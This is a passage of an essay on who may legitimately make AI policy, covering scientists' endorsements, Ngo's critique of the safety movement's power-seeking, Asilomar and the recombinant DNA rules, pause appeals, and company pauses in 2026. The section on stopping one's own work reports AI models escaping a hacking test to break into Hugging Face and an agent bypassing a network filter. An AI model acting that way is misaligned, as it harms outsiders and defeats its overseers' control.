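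Endorsing a candidate did much more damage. The journal *Nature* endorsed Joe Biden for president in 2020. In *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19*, Zhang (2023) showed news of the endorsement to some of 4,260 Americans and not to others. Donald Trump's supporters trusted the journal much less after reading the news, asked for fewer of its articles on vaccines, and lost some trust in scientists generally. Biden's supporters hardly changed. The endorsement also did little to change what people thought of either candidate.

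A later study, *Politicized Scientists* (Alabrese, Capozza and Garg, 2024), supports the same conclusion. In it, 1,700 Americans rated invented academic profiles with posts based on real ones. Participants found politically neutral scientists the most credible. The stronger a scientist's political posts were, to the left or to the right, the less participants trusted the scientist and wanted to read the work.

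None of these experiments used AI researchers, and reactions to a paragraph or a profile on a screen may fade by the next day. Still, the experiments suggest that a safety researcher can support a reporting rule without losing much trust, as long as the rule isn't associated with a political party, and that she risks losing more by spending money in an election. That trust is useful to an adviser, but it doesn't give her the right to decide policy, and people can trust an adviser whose advice is bad.

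### Accumulated power

Each of the six justifications concerns a single act, such as a letter, a meeting or a draft. Richard Ngo, who then worked at OpenAI, was worried about the combined effect of such acts. In *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies*, Ngo (2024) calls the AI safety community "structurally power-seeking", meaning that it tends to take actions that significantly increase its power, whatever its motives. His examples include raising a lot of money, gaining influence in governments and companies, preferring people worried about AI risk for jobs and grants, trying to prevent the release of research and model weights, and recruiting students.

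He grants that every movement does some of this and that it can be right to do so. He thinks the AI safety movement does more of it than most advocacy groups, for three reasons. Its members judge actions mainly by their results, and power helps them get results. They feel that time is short and that the rest of the world will notice too late, and they concentrate on elites.

Ngo also argues that the world defends itself against people who gather power. His examples are attacks on billionaire philanthropy, conspiratorial press stories, and the movement for openly released AI models. Outsiders react this way even to good arguments, and he thinks they have reason to, because people who want power for its own sake also make good arguments. He expects the struggles over AI to grow and to attract people who are very good at winning them.

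Ngo advises favouring legitimacy by informing the public and building mechanisms that keep power from concentrating. He would also have safety advocates care more about whether decision-makers are competent and less about whether they already share the advocates' fears. Above all, he wants researchers to stop seeing it as their job to *ensure* a good outcome, because someone who must guarantee the result has to control other people who might spoil the plan. He says they should aim instead to contribute things that will help if the rest of the world cooperates. His stated reason for such work is that people are less likely to perceive it as a grab for power, so he mostly uses "legitimacy" in the descriptive sense, and a group could follow his advice only to look better.

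Some readers disagreed with the advice. Will Aldred proposed that safety advocates should also get better at winning power struggles, though he admitted this was uncooperative. Lukas Gloor thought that people who don't take AI risk seriously are somewhat likely to lack important kinds of competence, so choosing competent people and choosing worried ones would often mean choosing the same people. Ngo replied that worried people usually lack a different kind of competence. People who are good at taking abstract ideas seriously tend to be worse at operating in fast and messy situations, and vice versa. If he is right, a government staffed only by people who saw the danger early would have a serious weakness.

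One reader disputed Ngo's comparison of AI safety with other advocacy groups, noting that the Sierra Club and the Fabian Society also set out to reorganise society and that nobody had measured whether AI safety seeks more power than they did. Ngo replied that he had claimed only "most" advocacy groups, and he conceded that he wasn't certain. Several readers objected that his employer was trying to build the most powerful technology in history, and that much of what he called power-seeking was an attempt to stop it. He had already acknowledged that AI companies seek power too, and he added a note about his job after readers complained that he had left it out. His conflict of interest is a reason to check his examples, most of which are public.

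Another objection was that the community is not united, since its members quarrel and a major funder had refused to support some of its best-known organisations. Ngo answered that rival churches also look very different to their members but much alike to outsiders, and that groups with overlapping friends, motives and policies can form a base of power even while they argue. His answer is persuasive when the groups want the same laws, but the objection is stronger when they oppose each other's.

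One reader replied that asking the American government to restrict dangerous AI does not make someone noticeably more powerful, whereas imposing the restriction herself would. That is true of a single request, but Ngo had already pointed out that many proposed regulations would, in practice, let safety specialists decide which models a company may release. A researcher who campaigns for a licensing body and expects to staff it is asking for some of that power herself. She could answer the objection by supporting rules on who may serve there, how long they may stay and who can overrule them.

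A reader who later posted a review under Ngo's essay rated it worthless for a different reason. The reader argued that once AI became a leading political issue in the United States, it would divide the parties whatever safety researchers did, unless the country changed its voting system. Advocates would then have to choose between making AI prominent and getting laws passed. If this forecast is correct, it greatly weakens Ngo's practical argument that researchers who behaved cooperatively would face less backlash. Researchers would still lack a mandate, which is the other reason for leaving decisions to people who have one.

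## The rules for recombinant DNA research, 1974–1977

In July 1974, eleven American biologists asked colleagues around the world to stop doing certain experiments, including some they wanted to do themselves. No voter or government had asked them to. By February 1977, a scientists' conference, a federal agency and a city council had each made rules for this research. The case shows fairly precisely when the scientists' advice became binding on other people.

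The experiments used recombinant DNA, which researchers make by cutting DNA from different organisms and joining the pieces. They then usually put the joined DNA into *Escherichia coli*, a bacterium that copies it while multiplying. *E. coli* also lives in the human gut, so an escaped strain might spread. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters into *E. coli*. The microbiologist Robert Pollack telephoned Berg to object, and Berg consulted other colleagues and postponed the experiment (Fredrickson 1991, *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*).

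Within two years a new enzyme had made it much easier to join pieces of DNA. Scientists at a conference in June 1973 asked the National Academy of Sciences, a private body that advises the American government, to look into the hazards. The Academy asked Berg to form a committee, and he chose the other members himself.

### The letter

The committee's letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues), appeared in *Science* on 26 July 1974. It asked scientists to defer two types of experiment. The first would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins they did not already make. The second would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself, such as the small rings that bacteria pass to one another. The letter also asked the director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder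 of medical research, to set up an advisory committee to write guidelines, and it called for an international meeting early in 1975. The signers conceded that they were acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that some worthwhile experiments might never be done.

Some recipients resented the request. Ephraim Anderson, a British bacteriologist, wished the statement had been "presented less pompously". But Roy Curtiss of the University of Alabama pledged to stop work he had already begun and argued for tighter limits. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, many scientists protested but everyone observed the moratorium.

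The letter was advocacy, because each laboratory could decide whether to comply. Still, a young scientist may have found it hard to refuse, because the signers included James Watson, who had helped discover the structure of DNA, and panels of fellow scientists decided who got federal grants. The signers answered to the Academy, which had endorsed the letter, and to nobody outside science. That lack of outside accountability matters less since they were asking for restraint, beginning with their own, and exposed no bystander to a new danger. The pause delayed work by about seven months, and scientists could end it whenever they liked.

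### The conference at Asilomar

The international meeting took place from 24 to 27 February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the California coast. *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA*, by Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, gives a total of 155 participants: 83 from American institutions, 51 from abroad and 21 from the news media. Fredrickson's list has only 16 journalists. The organisers invited people who did this research or planned to, people the session chairmen chose, and experts on the hazards. Berg settled the final list of invitees. NIH's cancer institute and the National Science Foundation paid for the meeting with federal money.

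Reporters could attend the conference only if they filed nothing until it was over. The organisers recorded the sessions but asked the Academy not to let anyone copy the tapes. On the third day participants received an open letter in which Science for the People, an activist group of scientists, said that molecular biologists could not wisely regulate the field alone and that the moratorium should continue until the public had a say. Participants never formally discussed the letter at the conference.

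Most of the conference programme concerned how to keep organisms inside the laboratory. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975) wrote in *Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* that containment should match the estimated risk as closely as possible. Physical containment relied on equipment, buildings and careful habits, while biological containment used bacteria, and carriers for the new DNA, that were too delicate to survive or spread outside the laboratory. During the conference, one group of researchers worked late and had designed a safer carrier on paper by morning.

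| Risk level | Experiments it covered | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Hazards that scientists could assess accurately and expected to be very small | Laboratory coats, prompt disinfection, no eating or smoking |
| Low | New kinds of organism unlikely to be more harmful than the originals | No pipetting by mouth, restricted access, safety cabinets for work that makes fine droplets |
| Moderate | A real chance of making something that causes disease or disrupts ecosystems | Gloves, filtered vacuum lines, air pressure that keeps germs in, and weakened bacteria or carriers |
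| High | Possible severe harm to workers or the public | Air locks, showers on leaving, treated air and waste, and rigorously tested bacteria and carriers |

Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature would normally need only the minimal level. Cloning DNA from mammals or birds called for the moderate level and weakened carriers, because that DNA might contain hidden viruses. The statement deferred some experiments: cloning DNA from highly dangerous germs, cloning toxin genes, and growing more than ten litres of any culture that could make a harmful product.

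Critics have concentrated on what the agenda left out. Sheila Jasanoff, Benjamin Hurlbut and Krishanu Saha, who study science and democracy, wrote in *CRISPR Democracy* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2015) that it explicitly excluded ethics and biosecurity, barely touched on ecology, and omitted the deliberate release of modified organisms, industrial production, patents and effects on farmers. This slightly overstates the gaps, since "Ethical and legal concerns" was one of the five subjects on the programme and the final statement warned of serious problems from large-scale use in industry, medicine and agriculture. But the session on ethics and law consisted mainly of lawyers talking about liability and regulation, and nobody at the meeting had the job of pursuing the problems the statement raised. Philippe Kourilsky, a French participant, later regretted that there were no ecologists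 with a global outlook.

The meeting may also have produced results only because its agenda was narrow. Twenty-five years later, one of its four non-scientific participants reconvened many of its leaders. In the Genetic Literacy Project's *The Asilomar conference and its lessons for the regulation of gene-editing* (2015), he reported their consensus that the conference had succeeded only because the organisers kept to questions of safety.

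### From a show of hands to federal rules

David Baltimore, one of the organisers, told the opening session that if the participants could not agree, there was nobody else to turn to. The lawyers disagreed, telling the scientists that the public was paying for the research and that government would insist on having a say. One suggested that even the Secretary of Labor might make the final decision. By Fredrickson's account, this frightened the scientists into uniting.

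The organisers wrote a provisional statement overnight and put it to the meeting on the last morning. Participants first voted overwhelmingly to end the pause and proceed with the work under safeguards. They then argued over the details until lunch, when Berg called for a vote on the whole statement. Stanley Cohen, who had signed the 1974 letter, protested that he could not support something without seeing its wording. Four or five people, including Cohen and Watson, voted against the statement, and the organisers revised the text afterwards.

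Earlier in the week the biologist Sydney Brenner had said the conference's purpose was not "to decide what's to be done in America next week". On 28 February, the day after the conference ended, NIH's new advisory committee met for the first time and adopted the provisional statement as interim rules for federally supported laboratories.

The conference made a recommendation, which took effect only through a federal committee. But scientists had requested that committee in their 1974 letter, and it took one day to adopt a text that the conference participants had barely had time to read. It's hard to see this as an independent decision. A laboratory could refuse the rules only by giving up federal money, and the public could not refuse the risk at all. This is the main difference from the letter, which had called for a pause. The conference let scientists resume their work, and anyone living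 near a laboratory would share the consequences of a mistake. NIH could change the rules and answered for them through a cabinet secretary to the President, but nobody could have recalled an organism that had escaped and spread.

NIH then spent more than a year on permanent guidelines, which it released on 23 June 1976. They drew largely on the Asilomar discussions and labelled the levels of physical containment P1 to P4. They bound only institutions that took NIH money, so a private company without it could ignore them. The next month Senator Edward Kennedy, who had begun hearings on the subject in April 1975, congratulated NIH and welcomed its involvement of people from outside research. But he and a colleague also wrote to the President about applying the guidelines to other agencies and to industry.

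Kennedy wanted a national commission for biology like those that regulated atomic energy. According to Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech's 1st "Asilomar Moment"* (2015), he put off action in September 1977, and the legislation died in a House committee, partly because two of the chairmen involved disliked each other. Some scientists had lobbied for a federal law that would override local ones, so they would not have to repeat the argument in every town.

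### Cambridge and its review board

They were thinking mainly of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard University and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Harvard was planning a P3 laboratory. Some local biologists objected, and the mayor, Alfred Vellucci, took up their cause. The city council held two public hearings in the summer of 1976. At the second, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*, the council voted 5–4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium on P3 and P4 work and for a citizens' board to study the danger. Reason's *The Scientists' Faustian Bargain* portrays the politicians as demagogues exploiting the work of scientists who had already taken every possible precaution.

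Some people advised the city manager, James Sullivan, to choose a board that mixed supporters and opponents with a few neutral members, but he thought the two camps would spend their time trying to win over the neutrals. Others wanted biologists because the subject was so complex, but biologists were the people who disagreed, and many had an interest in the outcome. Sullivan therefore picked residents who did no recombinant DNA research. He named the board in August 1976, with the city's health commissioner as chairman. The other members were a former mayor who ran a business, a former city councillor, a structural engineer, a doctor who specialised in infectious diseases, a public health nurse, a nun who served as secretary to a hospital's board, a member of a neighbourhood committee, and Sheldon Krimsky, an academic who later wrote a history of the controversy.

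Sullivan asked them to advise on whether P3 research might harm public health in the city. They could hire scientific consultants, inspect laboratory plans, question officials, hear from residents, and request reports from the two universities' own safety committees.

In January 1977 the board recommended that P3 work go ahead under the NIH guidelines with some modest extra conditions. For instance, the universities' safety committees had to include laboratory technicians as well as scientists, and workers had to have safety training, according to the National Library of Medicine. The council adopted the recommendations on 7 February 1977, and they became law (Dalton, *City Council Approves DNA Research*). A new Cambridge Biohazards Committee took over supervision. Three former board members advised it that December (Dahl, 1977, *DNA Panel Hears Advice, Ponders Goals*).

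The board's decision differed from Asilomar's mainly in who made it, since people who lived near the laboratories now had a say. *Asilomar Goes Underground*, a history of the Boston area's debate, notes that Ann Arbor, Michigan, had tried to regulate the research earlier, and that the Cambridge hearings had the lasting effect of making the research a matter of urban public health instead of national research policy.

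The board does well on the four questions. It gave advice, and the council was free to decide whether to make that advice law. Councillors had split 5–4 on the moratorium and had no reason to approve the board's advice automatically. Harvard and MIT could not refuse the ordinance, but they could argue against it, and the council, which answered to voters, could repeal it. Some harms were harder to reverse. The Harvard biologist Thomas Maniatis moved his work to a laboratory in New York, Xconomy reports, and other researchers went abroad.

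Berg and others doubted that laypeople could follow the science. According to the National Library of Medicine, they protested on those grounds when the Secretary of Health, Education, and Welfare later ordered NIH to add several non-scientists to its advisory committee. The Cambridge board is evidence that laypeople can follow it. The Harvard Crimson reported that the board impressed two eminent Harvard scientists on opposite sides, George Wald and Matthew Meselson. Wald's praise counts for more, since he opposed the research and the board had just recommended allowing it. The board also partly answers Viehoff's worry that people who cannot judge a question can't judge which expert to trust either, because its nine members had months to learn and had staff and witnesses to learn from. Most citizens have neither that time nor that help, and Cambridge had an unusual number of scientists willing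 to explain both sides.

### Self-restraint or policy made in private

Berg himself concluded in a 2008 article, quoted in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), that in 33 years researchers had done countless experiments with recombinant DNA and none had endangered public health. In Scharpf's terms this is an output argument, and Fredrickson saw a flaw in it. He directed NIH when it issued the guidelines and had reason to claim the credit, but he thought that anyone judging Asilomar should ignore both the absence of disasters and the later benefits, because nobody there could have known about either. The safety record would also be good if the work had never been very dangerous.

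Kennedy complained that the scientists "were making public policy. And they were making it in private." He was largely right about the conference, where participants chosen by the organisers agreed on rules that a government committee adopted the next day. His complaint fits the letter poorly, since the letter was not binding and appeared in a journal that anyone could read.

*The Contestation of Tech Ethics* (2021) goes further and argues that the biologists turned a political problem into a technical one so that only biologists could credibly discuss it. It quotes a historian's judgement that "self-interest, not altruism, was most evident at Asilomar". *Trust in Science* quotes Berg admitting that the researchers had feared public debate would bring "crippling restrictions", which gives the argument some support. But self-interest and altruism are compatible. Scientists who wanted to keep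 politicians out still gave up months of work in a race for discoveries, and did so before any politician had threatened them.

Hurlbut returned to the subject in a 2025 essay for *Science* marking the fiftieth anniversary. In the essay, which the Center for Genetics and Society excerpted, he argued that such self-regulation can win the public's acquiescence for a while but that it eventually "engendered reactive distrust". The events of 1975 partly support him. Time's *DOOMSDAY* describes scientists leaving Asilomar believing they had calmed public fears, only to meet scare headlines. A more open meeting may not have prevented those headlines, because the alarming news was that scientists thought their own experiments might be dangerous.

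Some of the scientists concluded that they should have kept quiet. Watson called the moratorium "a silly emotional response", and in 1977 Berg wrote to a senator that the whole exercise had become "nightmarish and disastrous", according to Distillations, a history of science magazine. Their regret is understandable, but it suggests they had expected to warn of a public danger without the public helping to decide the response.

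### Asilomar in arguments about AI

AI researchers have cited the Asilomar conference for years. Katja Grace wrote a long case study of it, and *The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016) repeats some of the similarities to AI that she found, such as a new technology whose risks were hard to reason about. In 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from technology, held a conference on beneficial AI at the same site.

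People use the precedent to support different conclusions. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) cites it as evidence that scientists may voluntarily accept bans on research. They did accept one, but leading scientists had written it, most of them wanted it to end, and it lasted seven months. This is weak evidence that AI researchers would accept an open-ended ban enforced by governments. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* uses Asilomar to show that safety rules need not stop progress, which is a fair reading of what happened in biology. *The Contestation of Tech Ethics* treats Asilomar as a warning, comparing the topics missing from its agenda with the removal of "red lines", or absolute prohibitions, from the work of a European Commission expert group on AI.

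The comparison with AI fails most clearly on funding. NIH funded much of the biologists' research, so it could make a conference statement a condition of its grants within a day. The leading AI developers rely on investors and customers, so no public funder has that power over them. A developer that pauses its own work, as some have, decides for itself when to resume.

Commercial interests were also weak in 1975. Merck, General Electric and a few other companies had people at Asilomar, but according to the final statement, the new techniques still had no practical application. Stanford had applied for a patent on Cohen and Herbert Boyer's method in November 1974, less than four months after both men signed the letter, and Boyer co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976. The biologists had therefore agreed on their rules just before many of them had a financial reason to object.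 AI researchers are trying to agree on rules when products are already on sale, and a developer that holds back may lose customers to one that doesn't.

The hazards also differ. A laboratory can keep a bacterium behind an air lock or use one that cannot survive outside it. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) accepts Asilomar as a precedent for restricting dangerous research but argues that AI systems able to produce new knowledge quickly could spread dangerous information irreversibly. It proposes controlling access to computing power, which is harder to copy than software or data.

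Asilomar did not address the release of genetically engineered organisms. Jasanoff, Hurlbut and Saha trace the long fight over genetically modified crops, with its boycotts, lawsuits and wrecked test plots, to that omission. AI companies release their systems to millions of people, so a conference of AI researchers that settled only how to run experiments safely would also leave out release.

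## Calls to slow AI development and the companies' own pauses

The biologists of 1974 gave up some of their own experiments and asked colleagues to do the same. In AI, people began by asking others to stop. Between March 2023 and July 2026, researchers and their allies published three prominent, nonbinding appeals to slow or ban the most advanced work. In the summer of 2026, two leading developers paused parts of their own work, and by September their chief executives were talking about slowing down together. Unlike the earlier signatories, these executives had the power to carry out much of what the appeals called for.

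### Three appeals

The Future of Life Institute published the first appeal, dated 22 March 2023. It called on all AI laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. 31,810 people signed it. According to The Decoder, the signatories included the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, the businessmen Elon Musk and Steve Wozniak, and three researchers from DeepMind, one of the laboratories the appeal addressed.

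Fortune (2023) quoted the letter's line that decisions about AI "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders". But the letter's request went first to those same leaders, and governments were to impose a moratorium only if the companies would not agree to one. Some signatories were also unelected tech leaders, including Musk, who went on to run the AI developer xAI. The letter also said stronger systems should wait until "we are confident" that their effects would be good, without specifying who had to be confident. It called for a verifiable pause but, as Fortune noted, did not explain how to verify it.

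The companies were free to refuse the request, and they did not pause. Six months later Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the institute, told The Guardian that he had never expected the letter to stop them, because competition was too intense. He felt that many of the executives he spoke to privately wanted a pause but were trapped.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, still thinks the companies were right to refuse a pause in 2023. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that a pause made little sense then because nobody could have used the time well. He compared studying the dangers of such weak models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This is a fair point about laboratory research, but another of his reasons for slowing down now is that society needs time to deliberate about how people use AI. That reason also applied in 2023, when legislatures could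 have used the time even if researchers could not.

The Future of Life Institute's second appeal, in October 2025, called for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at nearly all intellectual work. The ban would last until scientists broadly agree that developers can build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and until there is "strong public buy-in". The appeal isn't addressed to anyone in particular, though only governments could enforce such a ban. The AI Safety Newsletter counted more than 50,000 signatories, including five Nobel laureates, religious leaders, and political figures from the left and the right.

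The second condition addresses a common complaint about safety researchers, because it denies them the final decision. The public could keep the ban even if every scientist agreed that superintelligence was safe. However, the statement requires public agreement only to lift the ban, not to impose it. A supporter can reply that consent normally works this way, since a surgeon needs a patient's permission to operate but not to refrain. This is a good reply where the danger is concerned, but a weaker one for people who would lose something by the delay, such as patients waiting for a treatment that AI might help to find. The statement also does not say whether a poll, an election or a referendum would count as public buy-in.

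No ban followed in the United States, where a year later Congress had passed no law restricting the development of superintelligence.

Employees of AI companies wrote the third appeal, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), and addressed it to the American government. On 28 July, Stan (2026) reported 1,134 signatories in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, and by late September there were more than 1,300. The signatories asked the government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", that is, the use of AI to do AI research. They wrote that each company and each country is under pressure not to slow down alone. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. The nonprofits Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI helped organise the letter, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international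 coordination to pace automated research*.

Many of the signatories help run the companies concerned. They include Amodei, several of Anthropic's other founders, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. A chief executive who signs such a letter is asking the government to make it easier for him to do something he could already partly do.

The signatories disagree with one another. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI wrote that he did not know what form the tools should take and hoped they would not be excessive. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but preferred having a plan to panicking. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder now at the developer Thinking Machines, wanted companies to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily, before the government got involved. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, admired the wording because people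 could sign it without agreeing on how bad the danger was or when to act. A legislator should therefore treat the 1,300 signatures as support for preparing, not for a slowdown itself.

This letter had more visible effects than the other two. *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed it in statements to CNN. On the day the letter appeared, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in a podcast interview that the industry might have to pace development so that society could adapt. Amodei took the phrase for the title of his September essay and linked to the letter. Its effect on the government is harder to trace. In September the White House arranged a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, but this is much less than the signatories wanted, and that summer's accidents may have done more to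 prompt it.

### What the polls asked

plex (2025), in *Statement on Superintelligence*, posted the October 2025 text to a forum, where a commenter quoted polling in its support. In that poll, 64% felt that superhuman AI should not be developed until it was proven safe, and only 5% supported what the pollsters called the status quo of "fast, unregulated development". Few people would choose an option described like that. A respondent who wants AI companies to move quickly under sensible rules would not have chosen it either.

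*AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) cites two later polls of Americans. In a Wall Street Journal poll, 57% favoured immediate federal regulation and 63% favoured pausing AI development and data centre construction so that safeguards could be put in place. In a Quinnipiac University poll, 86% said they would support independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development". Austin does not give the sample sizes or full questions, so the figures are hard to compare.

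The 63% said yes to a question that combined two things, so someone who objects to a data centre because of its noise or electricity use could have agreed without having any view about dangerous models. The 86% were asked about standards that might cause a delay, so the figure does not mean that 86% want one. As reported, none of the three questions specified how long a pause would last or what people might have to give up for it.

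Austin treats the polls as proof that American AI policy is undemocratic, arguing that officials have put their own preferences above the public's. But elected officials sometimes have good reasons to go against a poll, and voters can remove them for it. The polls are still strong evidence against the claim that a slowdown is a fringe idea held by safety researchers.

### Stopping one's own work

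In July 2026, during a test of their hacking ability, some of OpenAI's models escaped from the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The Decoder reported that, by OpenAI's account, the models were extremely focused on solving the test and had concluded that Hugging Face might hold solutions.

OpenAI then announced on 18 August that it had paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. It delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August, according to its own account, *Path to Astra*. Anthropic's models had also broken into outside organisations during tests. On 31 August, *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reported that Anthropic had halted external hacking evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

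OpenAI began a second, wider pause in September. The Press Trust of India reported that an agent in training had bypassed a network filter on 20 September and queried an outside chatbot. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed American government websites. OpenAI stopped the affected run and said it would pause all other training, evaluation and tool use of its most capable models until it had more safeguards. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI also shelved the October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

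A company needs no public mandate to pause its own AI development. The decision belongs to its leaders, most of the burden falls on its staff, customers and investors, and no competitor has to follow. The leaders can also end the pause whenever they like, so outsiders cannot rely on it.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, for example, a set of rules the company wrote for itself, used to commit it to pausing development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor and Transformer reported that Anthropic dropped this commitment in February 2026. Under the new version, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The reasoning, as in the July letter, is that a careful company that stops alone may fall behind a careless one. That may well be correct, but the public had no right to enforce the pledge, and Anthropic could withdraw it without asking anyone.

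Amodei has openly acknowledged this lack of a mandate. He told Anderson Cooper that no one had elected him in a *60 Minutes* interview that aired on 16 November 2025 (Fortune, 2025; Quartz). According to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path*, he also said in that interview that he was "deeply uncomfortable with these decisions [about AI] being made by a few companies". In September 2026 he told Cooper on CNN that AI "belongs to all of us", according to International Business Times' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Tells CNN's Anderson Cooper He Fears AI*. Bolt (2026), in *Should Voters Get a Say on AI?*, put the "no one" answer from 2025 in a headline on 30 November 2026.

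The incidents of 2026 also make it harder to treat training as a company's private business. Hugging Face was not a customer of the models that attacked it, some of which OpenAI had not released. If a test can harm outsiders, a company that continues testing is making a decision on their behalf. It doesn't need their permission to stop, but it's much less clear that it may continue without it.

### Agreeing with competitors to slow down

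Amodei's September essay went further than a pause at one company. He gave two reasons for changing his mind. AI had begun to help build its own successors, so that progress since the summer had been drastically faster, and the Hugging Face attack showed what a group of disobedient agents would do. In 6 to 12 months, he feared, a more capable group could take over much of the internet's computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He proposed three steps:

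1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each leading developer gives outside evaluators the same continuing access as employees, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments and can report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. **Democratic coordination.** Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

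The second step would be very different from a company's own pause, because American competition law generally forbids competitors to agree to hold back their products. Customers lose when rivals stop competing. Amodei concedes that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging, and will require government support". But The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* also quotes him as saying that legislation takes time and that, in the meantime, companies "can and should voluntarily work together to set standards".

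The law protects people who would not be represented at such a meeting. If a group of leading companies slows down, businesses wait longer for better products, and a smaller developer may have to meet standards that its larger rivals wrote. Patients could lose most. Amodei begins his essay by recalling that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, and if an agreement delayed other cures, other families would lose people in the same way. He thinks an extra year or two of safety work would justify the delay, and he may be right. But this is a judgement about how to balance lives against risks, and expertise in training models is not enough to make it.

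Amodei also promises that coordinated pacing would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". This is meant to reassure companies, but it would worry a competition lawyer, because it could equally describe a deal among market leaders to keep their places. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, believes Amodei is sincere but reads the plan as a list of measures that all benefit Anthropic, which was ahead in the market and preparing to go public. He would rather the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law, held the companies liable for the harm their products cause.

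Karpf is right that a company's interest in a rule is a reason to examine the rule closely. But he overstates the case in saying that Amodei wants the industry to regulate itself, because Amodei calls on governments to require the other companies to match Anthropic's first step. A better test is whether Anthropic would support rules that burden it more than its rivals, which Amodei's essay does not settle.

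Altman and Musk endorsed the plan within hours, but the governments didn't. Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump replied that "whoever wins AI wins", and that the Chinese state newspaper Global Times called the plan an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance. Austin reports that Trump also threatened the companies with the government's "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" if they tried to slow development.

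On 29 September, Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that Trump called "morally binding". It approves regular meetings at which the companies "establish standards and best practices to improve the safety of their systems". Austin thinks this looks like a soft exemption from competition law that the administration can withdraw. The morning after the signing, the FTC's chairman, who had attended, revealed that his agency was investigating several of the signatories. Trump later appointed him to the task force that manages the government's relations with the companies.

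The accord improves on a private deal in one way, because an elected president has approved it and voters know that he did. But he has not changed the law, and Congress has set no terms for the meetings. Companies cannot tell which forms of cooperation the FTC will punish, nor does the public know what they may agree to. Meanwhile, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are setting up the Standards Authority for Frontier AI to coordinate pre-release testing and incident reporting. They say they modelled it on American stockbrokers' self-regulatory body. Austin points out that the brokers' body works because a federal agency supervises it, and that the AI body would have no such supervisor.

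In November, Amodei moved towards legislation with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which outlined a possible federal law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, "speed limits" to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and measures to pace the frontier. He called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", and said Anthropic had begun to follow parts of the outline voluntarily. Legislation is a better route than an agreement among companies, because Congress could hear the people who would be worse off, change the terms and answer for the result. He also wrote that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that AI could not be built safely, a decision that remains the company's until there is a law.

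### Letting outsiders watch

Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Altman promised to match Anthropic's pledge to admit evaluators. By November, evaluators had started work at Anthropic. A company that admits evaluators gives up some secrecy but takes no decisions away from anyone else, so the pledge itself needs no democratic mandate. It is harder to say how much the public can infer from a favourable report.

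Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Karpf answers that the government requires banks to accept supervisors and can impose heavy fines. He also asks who would pay the AI evaluators. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. If evaluators earn that much, he argues, the money will come from people with a stake in the company, and if they earn a fifth of that, he expects them eventually to apply for jobs there. He compares the arrangement to Enron's relationship with its auditor, Arthur Andersen. He also quotes another critic, SE Gyges, who wrote that Anthropic can revoke any authority over it held by METR, the evaluation organisation Amodei names as an example.

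Despite these objections, the evaluators can still catch a false claim, and a company that expelled them after a bad report would attract attention. They could also publish what they find, if their contracts allow it. But they cannot order anyone to stop, and the company chooses both the evaluators and the commitments they check. An evaluator appointed under a law would at least not need the company's permission to stay.

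### Releasing a model

Musk thought research itself was unlikely to slow, but suggested that companies could instead keep new capabilities from the public. This would protect people from misuse of a released model, but it would not have protected Hugging Face. It would also leave the most powerful systems with the few companies that built them.

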